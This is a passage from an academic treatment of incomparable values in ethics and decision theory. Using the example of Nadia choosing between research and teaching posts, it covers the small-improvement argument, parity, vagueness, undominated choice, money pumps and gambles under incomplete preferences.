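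Steps 1 and 3 are harder to defend than step 2. Nadia knows that she can't judge research to be better than teaching, but the argument requires that research is in fact not better. Philosophers disagree about whether her failure to rank the posts is good evidence for that, and about what follows if it is.

### Ignorance

One post may be better, or the two may be exactly equal, even if Nadia can't tell. Someone holding two parcels may not know which is heavier, even after a friend slips a coin into one, but one may still be heavier. Careers differ in so many ways that they are much harder to compare than parcels, so we should expect Nadia to be as unsure about A+ as she is about A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this explanation to Forrester, and Chang also finds it in Donald Regan. Regan argues from the requirements of practical reason that, in Moore's sense of "good", one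 of two things is always better unless they are equally good.

Chang replies with a case in which the person choosing seems to know everything relevant. Someone tastes a sharp, pungent coffee and a soothing, fragrant tea and judges that neither tastes better to them, a matter on which they are the authority. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. Jeff McMahan objected that the memory of the coffee may fade before they get to the tea, as had happened to him with whiskies. Chang therefore offers a choice between two dresses that a person can see side by side.

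Nadia has no such authority over which life would be better for her. For cases like hers, Chang describes a committee that must decide which of two philosophers has shown more talent in her writing. The members read everything, argue about it, consult experts and conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang thinks they have positive evidence for this conclusion and have not simply failed to find a winner. Anyone who says they are mistaken has to explain why careful people so often make the same mistake.

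Chang also gives an argument that does not depend on anyone's judgment of a particular pair. Nadia's research post would be better than teaching at a high enough salary and worse at a low enough one. If its salary changed by £1 at a time, it seems that no single pound could turn it from worse to better, so at some salary in between it must be neither. If the posts were equally good at that salary, adding 50p would make research better and taking away 50p would make it worse, so a difference of £1 would turn it from worse to better after all. The posts are therefore unranked at that salary.

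A defender of the ignorance view can say that one pound is sometimes enough to change which job is better. With the weights that favour work, teaching is better if the research post pays £42,833, and research is better if it pays £42,834. A single added gram can tip a pair of scales in the same way, though such precision seems absurd here. It is harder for the defender to explain what could make one exact set of weights correct if nobody could ever discover it.

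If Nadia merely doesn't know how the posts compare, "do what is best" makes sense. Either one post satisfies it or both do, and she has to find out which. Part of her uncertainty is like this, but she would probably still be torn if someone told her exactly how both lives would go. Ignorance also doesn't explain why the extra pay matters so little to her. Someone who had to bet on which of two parcels was heavier, and had no other reason to favour either, would bet on the one with the coin in it. Nadia has no reason to favour either post on the whole, yet another £500 does not lead her to prefer research.

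### What comparative words imply

Dorr and colleagues argue that the logic of comparative words guarantees a ranking. In their view, if "good" applies to two things in the same sense, one is at least as good as the other. They say the same of "funny", "healthy" and every other word with a comparative form. Because the rule covers only things the word applies to, it implies nothing about whether the Eiffel Tower is taller than the square root of two.

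Dorr and colleagues begin with inferences that people make without thinking. If someone tells Nadia that the teaching post is not as good as the research post, she will infer that the research post is better. If the posts were unranked, the statement would be true but her inference would be false. Other relations don't support this kind of inference. Nobody infers that a computer is part of a carburettor from the fact that the carburettor is not part of the computer. Dorr and colleagues think the best explanation is that comparative words never leave things unranked.

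Another of their arguments starts from the observation that a good job seems better than any job that is not good. Suppose A+ is just barely a good job, and A, which pays £500 less, just misses being one. Teaching is either a good job or not. If it is, it is better than A, so step 1 of the small-improvement argument is false. If it isn't, A+ is better than teaching, so step 3 is false. Someone who believes in unranked options could reply that two such options never fall on opposite sides of the line between good and not good. But the same reasoning applies to "very good" and "extremely good", and it would be strange if options could be unranked only when no such line separated them.

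Opponents can say that these inferences usually work but fail in unusual cases like Nadia's. Dorr and colleagues answer that many generalisations usually hold without seeming logically certain, so opponents still have to explain why these inferences seem logically certain.

Dorr and colleagues' account has an exception that may help the opponents more. *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit's philosophy book, is more edifying than *The Lord of the Rings* but less entertaining, so neither book is at least as edifying and entertaining as the other. They say that "edifying and entertaining" does not form a true comparative. But Chang allows that a covering value may be just a list of considerations. If "a good life for Nadia" is only short for "good for her work, her family and her income", comparisons of such lives may be exceptions too. However, "good" is a single word, and the inferences sound as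 natural with "good" as with "tall".

Even if the argument from language succeeds, it shows only that one post is better or the two are equal. It does not show which. Dorr and colleagues think Nadia's difficulty is explained by vagueness rather than ignorance.

### Vagueness

"Better" may have no exact boundary, just as "bald" has none. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the matter. Broome, a leading defender of the view that "better" is vague in this way, illustrates it with colours. Some colours are definitely redder than a given colour, some are definitely not, and others are borderline because different ways of making "redder" more precise give different answers.

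Nadia's two sets of weights are different ways of making "a better life" more precise. Research wins by 66 to 64 on the first set, and teaching wins by 68 to 60 on the second. If both sets are acceptable and nothing favours either, it is indeterminate which post is better. A+, the slightly improved research post, gets 67.5 points on the first set and 61.5 on the second, so it beats the original research post on both sets but beats teaching only on the first. This explains why a small improvement does not settle the choice.

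According to Dorr and colleagues, steps 1 and 3 seem true because people hear "not better" as "not definitely better". People similarly say that a man with thinning hair is not bald but not *not* bald either, and nobody takes this as a serious contradiction. Dorr and colleagues also note that philosophers who present such cases tend to hedge, saying that we "might claim" or "rationally judge" that neither option is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the view requires few new assumptions, since everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague.

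Broome went further in 1997 and argued that vagueness leaves no room for unranked options. He relied on what he called the collapsing principle. Gustafsson states it for comparative words in general in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?* (2018). Applied to "better", the principle is that if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then it is true that x is better than y.

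To see how this would rule out unranked options, suppose that research and teaching are unranked over some range of research salaries, and that the range has a vague upper edge. At a salary on that edge, it is false that teaching is better, and neither true nor false that research is better. By the principle, it is then true that research is better, which contradicts the assumption that the salary is on a vague edge. The edge would therefore have to be exact to the penny. "Better" seems far too vague for that, so there can be no such range, and every salary that seemed to be in it must be a borderline case.

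Dorr and colleagues agree with Broome about vagueness but reject his principle. In their counterexample, someone is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. If the original bronze weighs 100 kilograms and the crown weighs 5, the statue weighs either 100 or 105 kilograms, but it is indeterminate which. It is false that the original bronze is heavier than the statue, and not false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. Broome's principle then implies that the statue weighs more than 100 kilograms. The same reasoning implies that it weighs less than 105, which would be possible only if part of the crown belonged to the statue and part did not.

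Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, argues that the principle leads to a contradiction in any borderline case. Gustafsson denies this but still finds the principle implausible. Herlitz and Andersson (2018), in *A more plausible collapsing principle*, propose a weaker version meant to avoid the usual counterexamples. If the principle is false, vagueness can still explain Nadia's case, but the posts could also really be unranked.

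Chang argues that vagueness is the wrong explanation because people may settle borderline cases as they like. Suppose Jack has to classify Herbert, who is borderline bald, as bald or not bald, and nothing depends on it. He could flip a coin, and if Jill chose the other answer, they would not really disagree. But if they differed over whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, they would have something to argue about, such as which aspects of creativity matter most. Nadia would also object if a friend told her to pick either set of weights because both are acceptable. She wants to know how much her work and her father ought to matter.

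Dorr and colleagues reply that the line between good careers and other careers is certainly vague, yet disagreements about where it falls seem just as substantial as disagreements about which of two careers is better. Chang anticipates this kind of reply and says its defenders must explain why we can settle some borderline cases by stipulation but not others. That is a fair demand, but the example of good careers suggests that her contrast is between "bald" and evaluative words, rather than between what is vague and what is not.

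On the vagueness view, "do what is best" gives Nadia no definite answer. Either one post is best or the two tie, but it is indeterminate which of these is true. The usual and weaker versions of consequentialism still agree, because on any precise meaning of "better", a post that no alternative is better than is at least as good as every alternative. The vagueness view fits the way Nadia favours work on Monday and family on Thursday after thinking equally carefully both times. It fits less well with her feeling that she has not yet found the right answer.

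### Rough equality and parity

Some philosophers accept that neither post is better and that they are not exactly equal, but deny that this makes them incomparable. Parfit imagined two poets and a novelist competing for a literary prize. Neither the First Poet nor the Novelist is worse than the other. The Second Poet is slightly better than the First Poet, but need not be better than the Novelist. Parfit called the First Poet and the Novelist "roughly equal", a term James Griffin also used. It does not mean that the difference between them is small or that the choice hardly matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parfit thought this imprecision was "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts", not a result of vague words or ignorance.

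Chang's version of the idea is parity, a fourth way for options to compare besides "better", "worse" and "equally good". Chang asks us to imagine someone who recognises only "better" and "worse", and calls everything else incomparable. We would say this person had overlooked equality, and Chang thinks the rest of us have overlooked parity in the same way.

She uses her "chaining argument" to show that unranked things can be comparable. Talentlessi is now a very bad sculptor, and the covering value is creativity.

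1. Mozart and Michelangelo are unranked.
2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is plainly more creative.
3. A chain of imaginary sculptors leads from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, and each differs from the next only slightly and in only one respect.
4. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the chain, he is comparable with the next, because such a small difference cannot make very different artists incomparable.
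5. Therefore Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the chain, including Michelangelo.
6. Since neither artist is better and they are not equal, they must be comparable in some fourth way.

Nadia could build a similar chain, starting with a research post so dull and badly paid that teaching is plainly better and improving it a little at a time until it became the post she has been offered. If no single improvement could make the posts incomparable, she could compare her actual offers too.

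Chang limits step 4 to cases where people can balance one consideration against another. Suppose we could not compare one person's well-being with another's, and called an outcome better only if it was better for someone and worse for nobody. If Nadia had 10 units and her father 9 under A, and she had 9 and he had 10 under B, the outcomes would be incomparable. Giving Nadia one more unit under B would make B better. This small change would make incomparable outcomes comparable, so the chaining argument does not work for this kind of standard. A utilitarian who wants to apply the argument to total well-being must first show that people's gains and losses can be balanced against each other.

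Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that the chaining argument is a version of the heap paradox. Someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never seems to make someone rich. By adding pounds one at a time, we could conclude that nobody with a million pounds is rich. The reasoning fails because "rich" is vague. "Comparable with Mozart" may be vague too, in which case step 4 could seem true at every link of the chain even though comparability ends somewhere along it.

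Chang anticipated this worry. She suggested that comparability does not come in degrees, and she relied on her arguments that hard cases are not borderline cases of "better", "worse" or "equally good". Elson answers that his objection does not require them to be. Mozart and Michelangelo might be definitely incomparable, while some sculptors lower in the chain are borderline cases of being comparable with Mozart. Chang's arguments about hard cases do not exclude this possibility, since Michelangelo would not be a borderline case of anything. Broome's collapsing principle would exclude it, but Elson rejects that principle too. If Elson is right, the chaining argument does not prove that parity exists, though parity may still exist.

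Parity is also hard to represent with numbers. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang (2005) discusses Joshua Gert's proposal to represent each option's value as a range. On his rule, one option is better than another only if its whole range is higher. Nadia's two sets of weights give A a range of 60 to 66 and B a range of 64 to 68. These ranges overlap, so neither post is better, which seems promising. But A+ runs from 61.5 to 67.5, which also overlaps A's range, so on this rule A+ is not better than A. Chang rejects Gert's rule because it does not satisfy the basic axioms of comparability. She argues that, on reasonable assumptions, only one rule for ranges could allow for parity, and that this rule also has a consequence people might reasonably reject.

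If Nadia's posts are on a par, neither is best, so only the weaker version of consequentialism makes either choice right. Chang thinks that, roughly, a person may choose either. Parity also conflicts with completeness, so the standard gamble cannot give Nadia precise utilities that represent all her preferences.

Parity fits Nadia's own account of her choice well. She would say that she has compared the posts thoroughly, that each is excellent in its own way, that neither comes out ahead, and that £500 makes no difference. This is some evidence that parity describes her experience, but weaker evidence that the posts are on a par, because a person might say much the same if it were indeterminate how her options compared.

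### Incomparability

Raz accepts the small-improvement argument and concludes that the two careers in his example are incomparable. This is natural, because if neither is better and they are not equal, it is hard to say what other comparison could hold. Everyone already understands "better", "worse" and "equally good", whereas Chang has to argue that parity exists, and Elson's objection weakens her argument. People who believe there are several basic goods may also expect some incomparability. If research and closeness to a parent are valuable for unrelated reasons, there may be no truth about how a certain amount of one compares with a certain amount of the other.

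Elizabeth Anderson argues that comparing the overall value of two goods sometimes has no practical point, and that such a comparison is then neither true nor false. In her example, a person can save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anderson thinks most people would ask what they owe their mother and their friend, without asking which relationship is worth more. Chang replies that people do sometimes need such comparisons. Nadia seems to need one, because she owes her father some care wherever she lives, and that obligation does not settle which post to take.

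The example of Mozart and Talentlessi shows that a difference in kind is not enough to make goods incomparable. A defender of incomparability therefore has to say that Nadia can compare a bad version of one post with a good version of the other, but not good versions of both. They can add, as Elson suggests, that the boundary between these cases is vague. This position is consistent, but its defenders still have to explain why she can compare some versions of the posts and not others.

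As with parity, neither post is best on this view. But unlike parity, it gives Nadia no positive comparison on which to base her choice, and philosophers dispute whether she could still justify choosing one. If one person's well-being were incomparable with another's, a utilitarian could rank outcomes only when nobody lost. That would be a severe problem for utilitarianism, because almost any important decision makes someone worse off than they would otherwise have been.

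Nadia might well say that her two posts can't be compared, but people often say this of things that are merely very different. If a friend pressed her, she would probably add that the posts are well matched, which is a comparison. Incomparability fits her feeling that she has nothing left to consider, but not her feeling that the choice is close.

### When the total can still be ranked

So far the test has concerned Nadia's own life. A utilitarian ranks the options by total well-being, and that ranking may be clear even if her two possible lives can't be clearly ranked. With the invented amounts used earlier and either set of weights, research produces the higher total if Nadia would raise the chance of a treatment by one percentage point, and teaching does if she would raise it by only 0.1 percentage points.

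The two sets of weights give different posts the highest total only if she would raise the chance by between 0.46 and 0.66 percentage points. Outside that range, a utilitarian can tell her which post is best without settling how much her work and family should matter to her.

The range gets wider if people's well-being is hard to compare. In the earlier total, one of Nadia's father's points was assumed to be worth half of one of hers. If it could reasonably be worth anywhere from a third of one of hers to a whole one, his gain from her return would be between 10 and 30 points. The ranking of the totals would then be in doubt if she changed the chance by between 0.36 and 0.96 of a percentage point.

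Ignorance explains this wider uncertainty much better than it explains Nadia's uncertainty about her own life. Whether the treatment would work, and whether another biologist would develop it without her, are questions of fact, and better evidence could move her out of the doubtful range. But she has only two weeks, and nobody can estimate such a chance to a fraction of a percentage point. She may therefore have to choose without knowing whether the totals can be ranked.

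## Choosing when no option is best

Nadia cannot follow the instruction to do what is best if neither of her posts is at least as good as the other. Andersson and Herlitz say in *Value Incommensurability* that conventional consequentialism gives no guidance in such cases, and that rival theories have the same problem. The principle that people should do what they have most reason to do also gives no guidance if the reasons for one post are neither stronger than, weaker than, nor exactly as strong as the reasons for the other. Nadia still has to answer both employers within two weeks, so a utilitarian needs a rule for choosing when no option is best.

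### Best options and undominated options

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) points out that people may have to choose even if they haven't finished judging their options. He distinguishes aiming for an optimal option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from aiming for an undominated option, which no alternative is better than. Sen calls choosing an undominated option "maximization", although most people would use that word for choosing the best option.

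An optimal option is at least as good as every other option, so no option is better than it, which means it is undominated. But an undominated option may not be optimal if the ranking is incomplete. In a choice between two unranked posts, both are undominated because neither is better than the other, but neither is optimal because neither is at least as good as the other.

A consequentialist can therefore adopt the weaker version of consequentialism and choose an undominated option, meaning one that no other option is better than. This changes little, since the two versions differ only when every choice would be wrong under the stricter one. With a finite number of options, at least one is always undominated, unless "better than" forms a cycle, as Maurice's holiday preferences do.

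Under this rule Nadia may take either post. She may not take A if A+ is available, and she may not let both offers lapse while she makes up her mind, since no job would be worse than either post. The rule is stricter than "satisficing", the view that people may settle for what is good enough. A satisficer could take A even when A+ was available, if A was good enough.

A utilitarian applies the rule to total well-being, so it less often leaves Nadia free to choose either life. Even if she can't rank the two lives by how good they would be for her, the totals can be ranked unless her effect on the chance of a treatment falls within a narrow range.

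According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang rejects Sen's rule because she thinks only a positive comparison can justify a choice. "Not worse" is true of incomparable options as well as options on a par. Chang would let Nadia choose either post if they were on a par, but would consider neither choice objectively rational if they were incomparable. Raz replies that incomparable options can each have good reasons in their favour, and that a person is justified in acting on either set. The utilitarian has a practical reason to side with Raz, because Nadia has to do something, and a theory that justified none of her options would not help her choose.

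### Ranking options with several sets of weights

The standard gamble gave Nadia precise utilities only on the assumption of completeness. In 1962, Robert Aumann called this assumption "perhaps the most questionable" in utility theory (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). He thought several of the theory's assumptions described real people inaccurately, but that completeness was also hard to accept as a requirement of rationality.

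Aumann looked for a single utility function that would still be useful without completeness. Such a function gives a higher number to any option the person prefers, but an option can get a higher number without being preferred. For example, Nadia's work-first weights, which favoured research, correctly put A+ above A. They also put A above B, although she has no preference between those two. The option with the highest score is undominated, because any option preferred to it would have scored higher. One function is therefore enough to find Nadia an acceptable post, but not to show that the other post is acceptable too.

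Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, use a set of utility functions instead. They start with preferences that may be incomplete but meet the other standard conditions, over a range of outcomes that is mathematically well behaved. They prove that some set of utility functions U then represents those preferences as follows:

Gamble p is at least as good as gamble q if and only if p's expected utility is at least as high as q's on every function in U.

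One gamble is better than another if it does at least as well on every function and better on at least one. If each gamble does better than the other on some function, the two are unranked.

For Nadia, each function is an admissible set of weights, meaning one she could reasonably use. Suppose the raise in A+ is only £100 a year instead of £500, so the income score for research rises from 70 to 72. Let A− be the research post with £100 less, and B+ the teaching post with £100 more. Her other set, the family-first weights, favoured teaching.

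| | Income score | Total, work-first weights | Total, family-first weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 72 | 66.3 | 60.3 |
| A | 70 | 66 | 60 |
| A− | 68 | 65.7 | 59.7 |
| B+ | 52 | 64.3 | 68.3 |
| B | 50 | 64 | 68 |

A+ beats A on both sets of weights, so it is better. It beats B on one set and loses on the other, so A+ and B are unranked, just as A and B are. This is the pattern we look for in the small-improvement test. Gert's rule about ranges could not produce it, but comparing the posts one set of weights at a time does.

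Nadia doesn't need to check every set of weights between these two. An option that scores higher on both also scores higher on any mixture of them, so adding the mixtures to the set would change nothing. Dubra and colleagues show that, roughly speaking, the set is unique except for such additions.

The theorem does not determine which weights are admissible. One answer draws on a proposal by Wlodek Rabinowicz, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He suggests that one thing is better than another if rationality requires people to prefer it, and that two things are on a par if people may rationally prefer either. Each admissible set of weights would then represent preferences that a person may rationally have. Someone who thinks "better" is vague can use the same table and treat each set of weights as one way of making the word precise. Nadia may then choose any post, as long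 as no other is definitely better.

Whichever reading she accepts, the rule becomes more permissive as she admits more sets of weights. If she admitted every set, including one that gave all the weight to family and friends, she could choose even the version of the teaching post with very long hours over the research post, because it still scores higher for family and friends. A utilitarian who wants the rule to exclude bad choices has to defend limits on the weights.

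### Swapping down to a worse post

A person can also follow the rule at every step and end up worse off. Suppose Nadia accepts the research post (A). Before she moves, the school asks her to reconsider, and she swaps to the teaching job (B), since it is not worse. A week later the research group offers her its post again at £100 less (A−). A− scores 65.7 to B's 64 on the work-first weights and 59.7 to B's 68 on the family-first weights, so the two are unranked and she may swap again. If she does, she has the job she first accepted at a lower salary, which is worse on both sets of weights.

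The school could then offer its post again at £100 less, and so on. After 25 rounds, each job would pay £2,500 less than at the start. Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe a related sequence, known as a money pump, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. Someone swaps A for B, pays ten cents to turn B into B+, and then swaps B+ for A. They now have A again but ten cents less, and they can repeat the swaps.

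The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Nien-hê Hsieh's reply that the reasons for choosing an option often count against constant switching. Moving endlessly between two careers is much like having neither. A career usually succeeds only if the person stays with it, and success may also require becoming attached to it in a way that changes how attractive a later offer is. If Nadia kept moving between cities, she would finish no experiments and would not be part of her father's ordinary week. Her score after several swaps would be far lower than the table suggests, so the rule would forbid the later swaps.

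Hsieh's reply works well for careers, but some swaps don't change the options. For example, if Nadia changed her mind twice in a fortnight, before starting either job, she would lose £100 a year but wouldn't lose any experiments.

John Broome doubts that choosing always adds value to what a person has chosen, and he offers a different answer. When Nadia gives up research at £43,500 (A) for teaching (B), she also decides against research at £43,400 (A−), because it is a worse version of what she gave up. If the lower offer comes later, she should keep to that decision. She is free to change her mind, provided she repudiates her earlier choice. Broome does not think it irrational in itself to end up worse off than one could have been. He finds it puzzling only if a person endorses both decisions at a single moment. Nadia would then be endorsing the exchange of A for B and of B for A−, and so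 of A for A−.

This seems right about Nadia's reasons, but a consequentialist may find it hard to use. When the lower offer arrives, A is no longer available, so the only outcomes left to compare are B and A−. It is not obvious why a decision she made last week should affect which of them she may choose. Chang's answer, that Nadia can create a reason to stay with one post by committing herself to it, also goes beyond comparing outcomes.

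A consequentialist can do better by comparing plans. If Nadia expects both offers from the start, she can compare swapping twice, which leads to A−, with staying, which leads to A. Staying is better, so the rule forbids swapping twice. If she could not have expected the second offer, she loses £100 a year but made no mistake on the evidence she had. A utilitarian can also recommend a habit of sticking to past decisions unless something important changes, for the same reason that Smart and Railton recommend other useful habits. Bales and colleagues mention both remedies, planning ahead and taking past choices into account. They add that money pumps threaten many theories of rational choice, and that remedies designed for people with complete preferences may also work here.

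### A coin toss between two posts

Uncertainty raises a further problem. Caspar Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes someone with preferences like Nadia's, who prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but has no preference between A and B, A+ and B, or A and B+. He says that this attitude can amount to "tortured ambivalence" and asks how such a person should choose between gambles.

Suppose two agencies offer to place Nadia in one of two posts, and both would use the same coin toss to decide which. However the coin lands, the agencies would send her to opposite posts. The first agency would pay her an extra £100 a year in either post.

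| | Heads | Tails | Expected score, work-first | Expected score, family-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | A+ | B+ | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| Second gamble | B | A | 65 | 64 |

Each gamble gives her an even chance of research and an even chance of teaching. The first scores 0.3 higher on both sets of weights, so it is better according to the model. But if the coin lands heads, the first gamble gives her A+ and the second gives her B, and if it lands tails, the first gives her B+ and the second gives her A. The outcomes in each pair are unranked. So she knows that however the coin lands, the first gamble will not give her a better outcome than the second would have.

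Hare leans towards requiring the first gamble. He argues that the extra money counts in its favour, and that nothing the person knows of counts in favour of the other. He also compares the case with a simpler one, in which both agencies would send Nadia to the same post but only one pays the extra £100. She should obviously choose the agency that pays more. Her chances of ending up with each post at each salary are the same as in the original case, so if only those chances matter, she should choose the better-paid gamble there too.

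Under Hare's theory, "prospectism", a person may choose an option if and only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one complete ranking that fits all their actual preferences. Every such ranking puts A+ above A and B+ above B, so the first gamble always has the higher expected utility.

Bales and colleagues think Nadia may choose either gamble. They defend "Competitiveness", a principle that permits an act if, however the world turns out, its outcome is no worse than any alternative's. The second gamble passes this test whether the coin lands heads or tails. Hare himself gives an argument for this view. If Nadia could see how the coin had landed, she would have no preference between the agencies, and it seems she may adopt the attitude she knows she would have with more information.

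To answer Hare's argument about the extra money, Bales and colleagues imagine someone whose house has burnt down. A charity offers them a choice of two boxes. A coin toss decided which box got a voucher for a suit shop and which got one for a casual clothes shop, and the person does not rank the two vouchers. The right-hand box also contains a dollar. If the coin landed heads, the suit voucher is in the right-hand box, the casual voucher is in the left-hand box, and the charity adds a suit to both. Having a suit and casual clothes would be far better than any other result, and only the left-hand box can provide that, so the person should take it. But listing the contents separately favours the right-hand box, because each box has the same chance of containing each voucher and a suit, and only the right-hand box has the dollar.

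The example shows that people can go wrong by counting the parts of an outcome separately, much as Moore warned. A score for the whole outcome would include the special value of having both a suit and casual clothes, so the left-hand box would score higher. The example does not count against the expected scores in Nadia's case, because her scores are already for whole outcomes and the first gamble still has the higher expected score.

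Bales and colleagues also object that Hare's comparison with the simpler case depends on a fair coin. When both agencies would send Nadia to the same post, she should take the extra £100 whatever the odds. In the original case, her scores make the first gamble better on both sets of weights only if the chance of heads is between about 42.5 and 51.9 per cent. Outside that range, the gambles are unranked. Bales and colleagues find this mismatch surprising, but it arises because a biased coin makes one agency more likely to send her to research and the other more likely to send her to teaching. The extra money is then no longer the only difference between her prospects with each agency.

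*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) contains the most detailed case for the first gamble. Francis and Gustafsson defend the principle of stochastic dominance, which requires people to prefer one gamble to another if it gives them the same chances of outcomes they prefer. They first deny that Nadia may always adopt the attitudes of her better-informed self. Suppose she could bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet at all. She knows that with full information she would think one of the bets better than not betting. But it may still be irrational for her to bet, since she doesn't know which bet would win.

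They also suggest looking at the considerations behind each preference. Both of Nadia's gambles average 70 points for work and 60 for family and friends, but the first averages 62 for income and the second 60. She would gain in work on one side of the coin what she would lose on the other, and the same is true of family, so only income separates the gambles.

Their main argument begins with the second gamble, which gives B on heads and A on tails. If Nadia is indifferent between this and a gamble that gives A on heads and B on tails, the better-paid gamble must be preferable, because A+ is better than A and B+ is better than B. The question is whether she should be indifferent when the two posts are unranked. To prove that she should, they bring in an outcome that is worse in every way she cares about, here a miserable job M. They then consider gambles on three equally likely states:

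| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | M |
| Gamble 2 | M | B | A |
| Gamble 3 | B | M | A |
| Gamble 4 | B | A | M |

Gambles 1 and 2 differ only in which of two equally likely states gives A and which gives M. A is plainly better than M, so this swap involves no unranked options, and Nadia should be indifferent between the two gambles. For the same reason, she should be indifferent between gambles 2 and 3, which differ only by a swap of B and M, and between gambles 3 and 4, which differ only by a swap of A and M. If indifference carries over from each pair to the next, she is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. These have the same result in state 3, so she can ignore that state. She must then also be indifferent between getting A in state 1 and B in state 2, and getting B in state 1 and A in state 2.

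Defenders of the second gamble have to reject one of these steps. They could say that indifference doesn't carry over when some options are unranked, or that Nadia isn't entitled to ignore a state in which two gambles give the same result. Either reply means giving up a principle that looks at least as secure as Competitiveness. The case for the better-paid gamble is therefore stronger, and a utilitarian who uses the set-of-weights model can explain why it is better.

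Accepting this verdict also helps with some sequences of swaps. Suppose Nadia must decide in advance whether to accept an offer that is equally likely to be B in exchange for A or A− in exchange for B. Keeping what she has gives an expected score of 65 on the work-first weights and 64 on the family-first weights. Swapping gives 64.85 and 63.85, so she should refuse, although she could accept either offer if she knew which one it was. Prospectism also permits either swap when she knows which it is, because each of the two posts is best on one set of weights. *Ensemble prospectism* (Kaivanto 2017) refines Hare's theory to avoid Martin Peterson's money-pump argument against it.

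The same reasoning matters when different people take the steps and cannot solve the problem by sticking to a plan. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, considers acts that would do great harm if everyone did them, such as driving a car that burns a lot of fuel. If some outcomes are on a par, there could be a series in which each additional driver makes things no worse, yet the last outcome is worse than the first. Sen's rule would seem to let everyone drive. Hedden replies that, on one theory of choice under parity, consequentialists can still forbid such acts. Going by Nadia's scores, the reason may be that drivers don't know where they are in the series, and the steps together add up to a loss on every set of weights. If a driver is equally likely to be at any step, driving has a negative expected effect on every set of weights.

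### Preferring a coin toss to a compromise

More strangely, the set-of-weights model can imply that someone should prefer a coin toss between two options to a third option, even though she thinks neither of the two is better than the third. Suppose the job in the hospital laboratory, an hour from Nadia's father, scores 69 for work, 60 for family and friends and 60 for income. Its total is 64.5 on the work-first weights and 63.6 on the family-first weights. It is unranked against both research and teaching, so it is undominated among the three jobs. But a coin toss between research and teaching has an expected score of 65 on the work-first weights and 64 on the family-first weights, so the model implies that Nadia should prefer the coin toss to the hospital job.

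Lederman finds preferences of this kind objectionable. Under his principle of "Negative Dominance", a person who prefers one gamble to another must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. In his example, a consumer has no settled rate of exchange between apples and oranges. They do not prefer either of two trades to what they have now: gaining four apples and losing two oranges, or gaining four oranges and losing two apples. A coin toss between these trades gives them, on average, one more apple and one more orange, which seems attractive. But they will end up with one of the trades, and they prefer neither to what they have.

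Hare's gamble does not violate Negative Dominance, because A+, a possible result of the first gamble, is better than A, a possible result of the second. Negative Dominance is therefore easier to accept than a principle that compares gambles separately for heads and for tails. Lederman proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, Negative Dominance conflicts with independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. He develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence, whereas the model of Dubra and colleagues keeps independence and gives up Negative Dominance.

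Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance with an example about pay and holidays. One job package offers $160,000 and 35 days of holiday. The alternative is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. A person who values money and holidays at a steady rate would presumably prefer the certain package, since it offers more of both than the gamble does on average. Yet they might not rank it against either of the two packages the gamble could give them.

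The dispute matters more to utilitarians when the gamble affects two people. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) combine Negative Dominance with a principle they call "Personal Good". Roughly, one lottery is better overall than another if it gives some people better chances and everyone else equally good chances. To apply their argument to Nadia, suppose that her friend Marek has the same two offers and the same scores as she does.

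| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Nadia gets A, Marek gets B | Nadia gets B, Marek gets A |
| Second lottery | Both get A+ | Both get B |

The first lottery gives one of them A and the other B, with an even chance of who gets which. The second has an even chance of giving both A+ or both B. Each person's prospects are better in the second lottery, so by Personal Good it is the better lottery. But two people with A+ are unranked against one with A and one with B, and so are two people with B. No possible outcome of the second lottery is better than any possible outcome of the first, so by Negative Dominance the second lottery cannot be better.

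Tarsney and colleagues present this as an argument that lives are never incomparable. Anyone who disagrees has to give up one of the two principles, and they think the most natural one to give up is Negative Dominance. A utilitarian has a further reason to keep Personal Good, because it is close to the Pareto condition in Harsanyi's argument and expresses the thought that an outcome matters because of what it does for people. On the set-of-weights model, the second lottery has a higher expected total than the first on both sets of weights, with 130.3 against 130 on the work-first weights and 128.3 against 128 on the family-first weights.

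Giving up Negative Dominance also settles the earlier dispute. The principle that compares gambles separately for heads and for tails implies Negative Dominance, so a utilitarian who rejects Negative Dominance must reject that principle too, and can then require choosing the better-paid gamble. This is easiest for someone who thinks that unranked options are cases of vagueness, since the better-paid gamble is better on every precise meaning of "better". It is harder for someone who thinks that A and B are incomparable, because they need another reason to trust averages of values that can't be traded off exactly.

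The hospital job is still a problem for the model, because many people would choose a compromise over a coin toss and not think themselves irrational. Some of them may value a balanced life in addition to the goods in it, in which case the scores of 64.5 and 63.6 are too low. Others may dislike leaving an important decision to chance, which the scores also leave out. But if Nadia has neither reason, she has to accept the coin toss or give up the model.

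### Promoting some goods and respecting others

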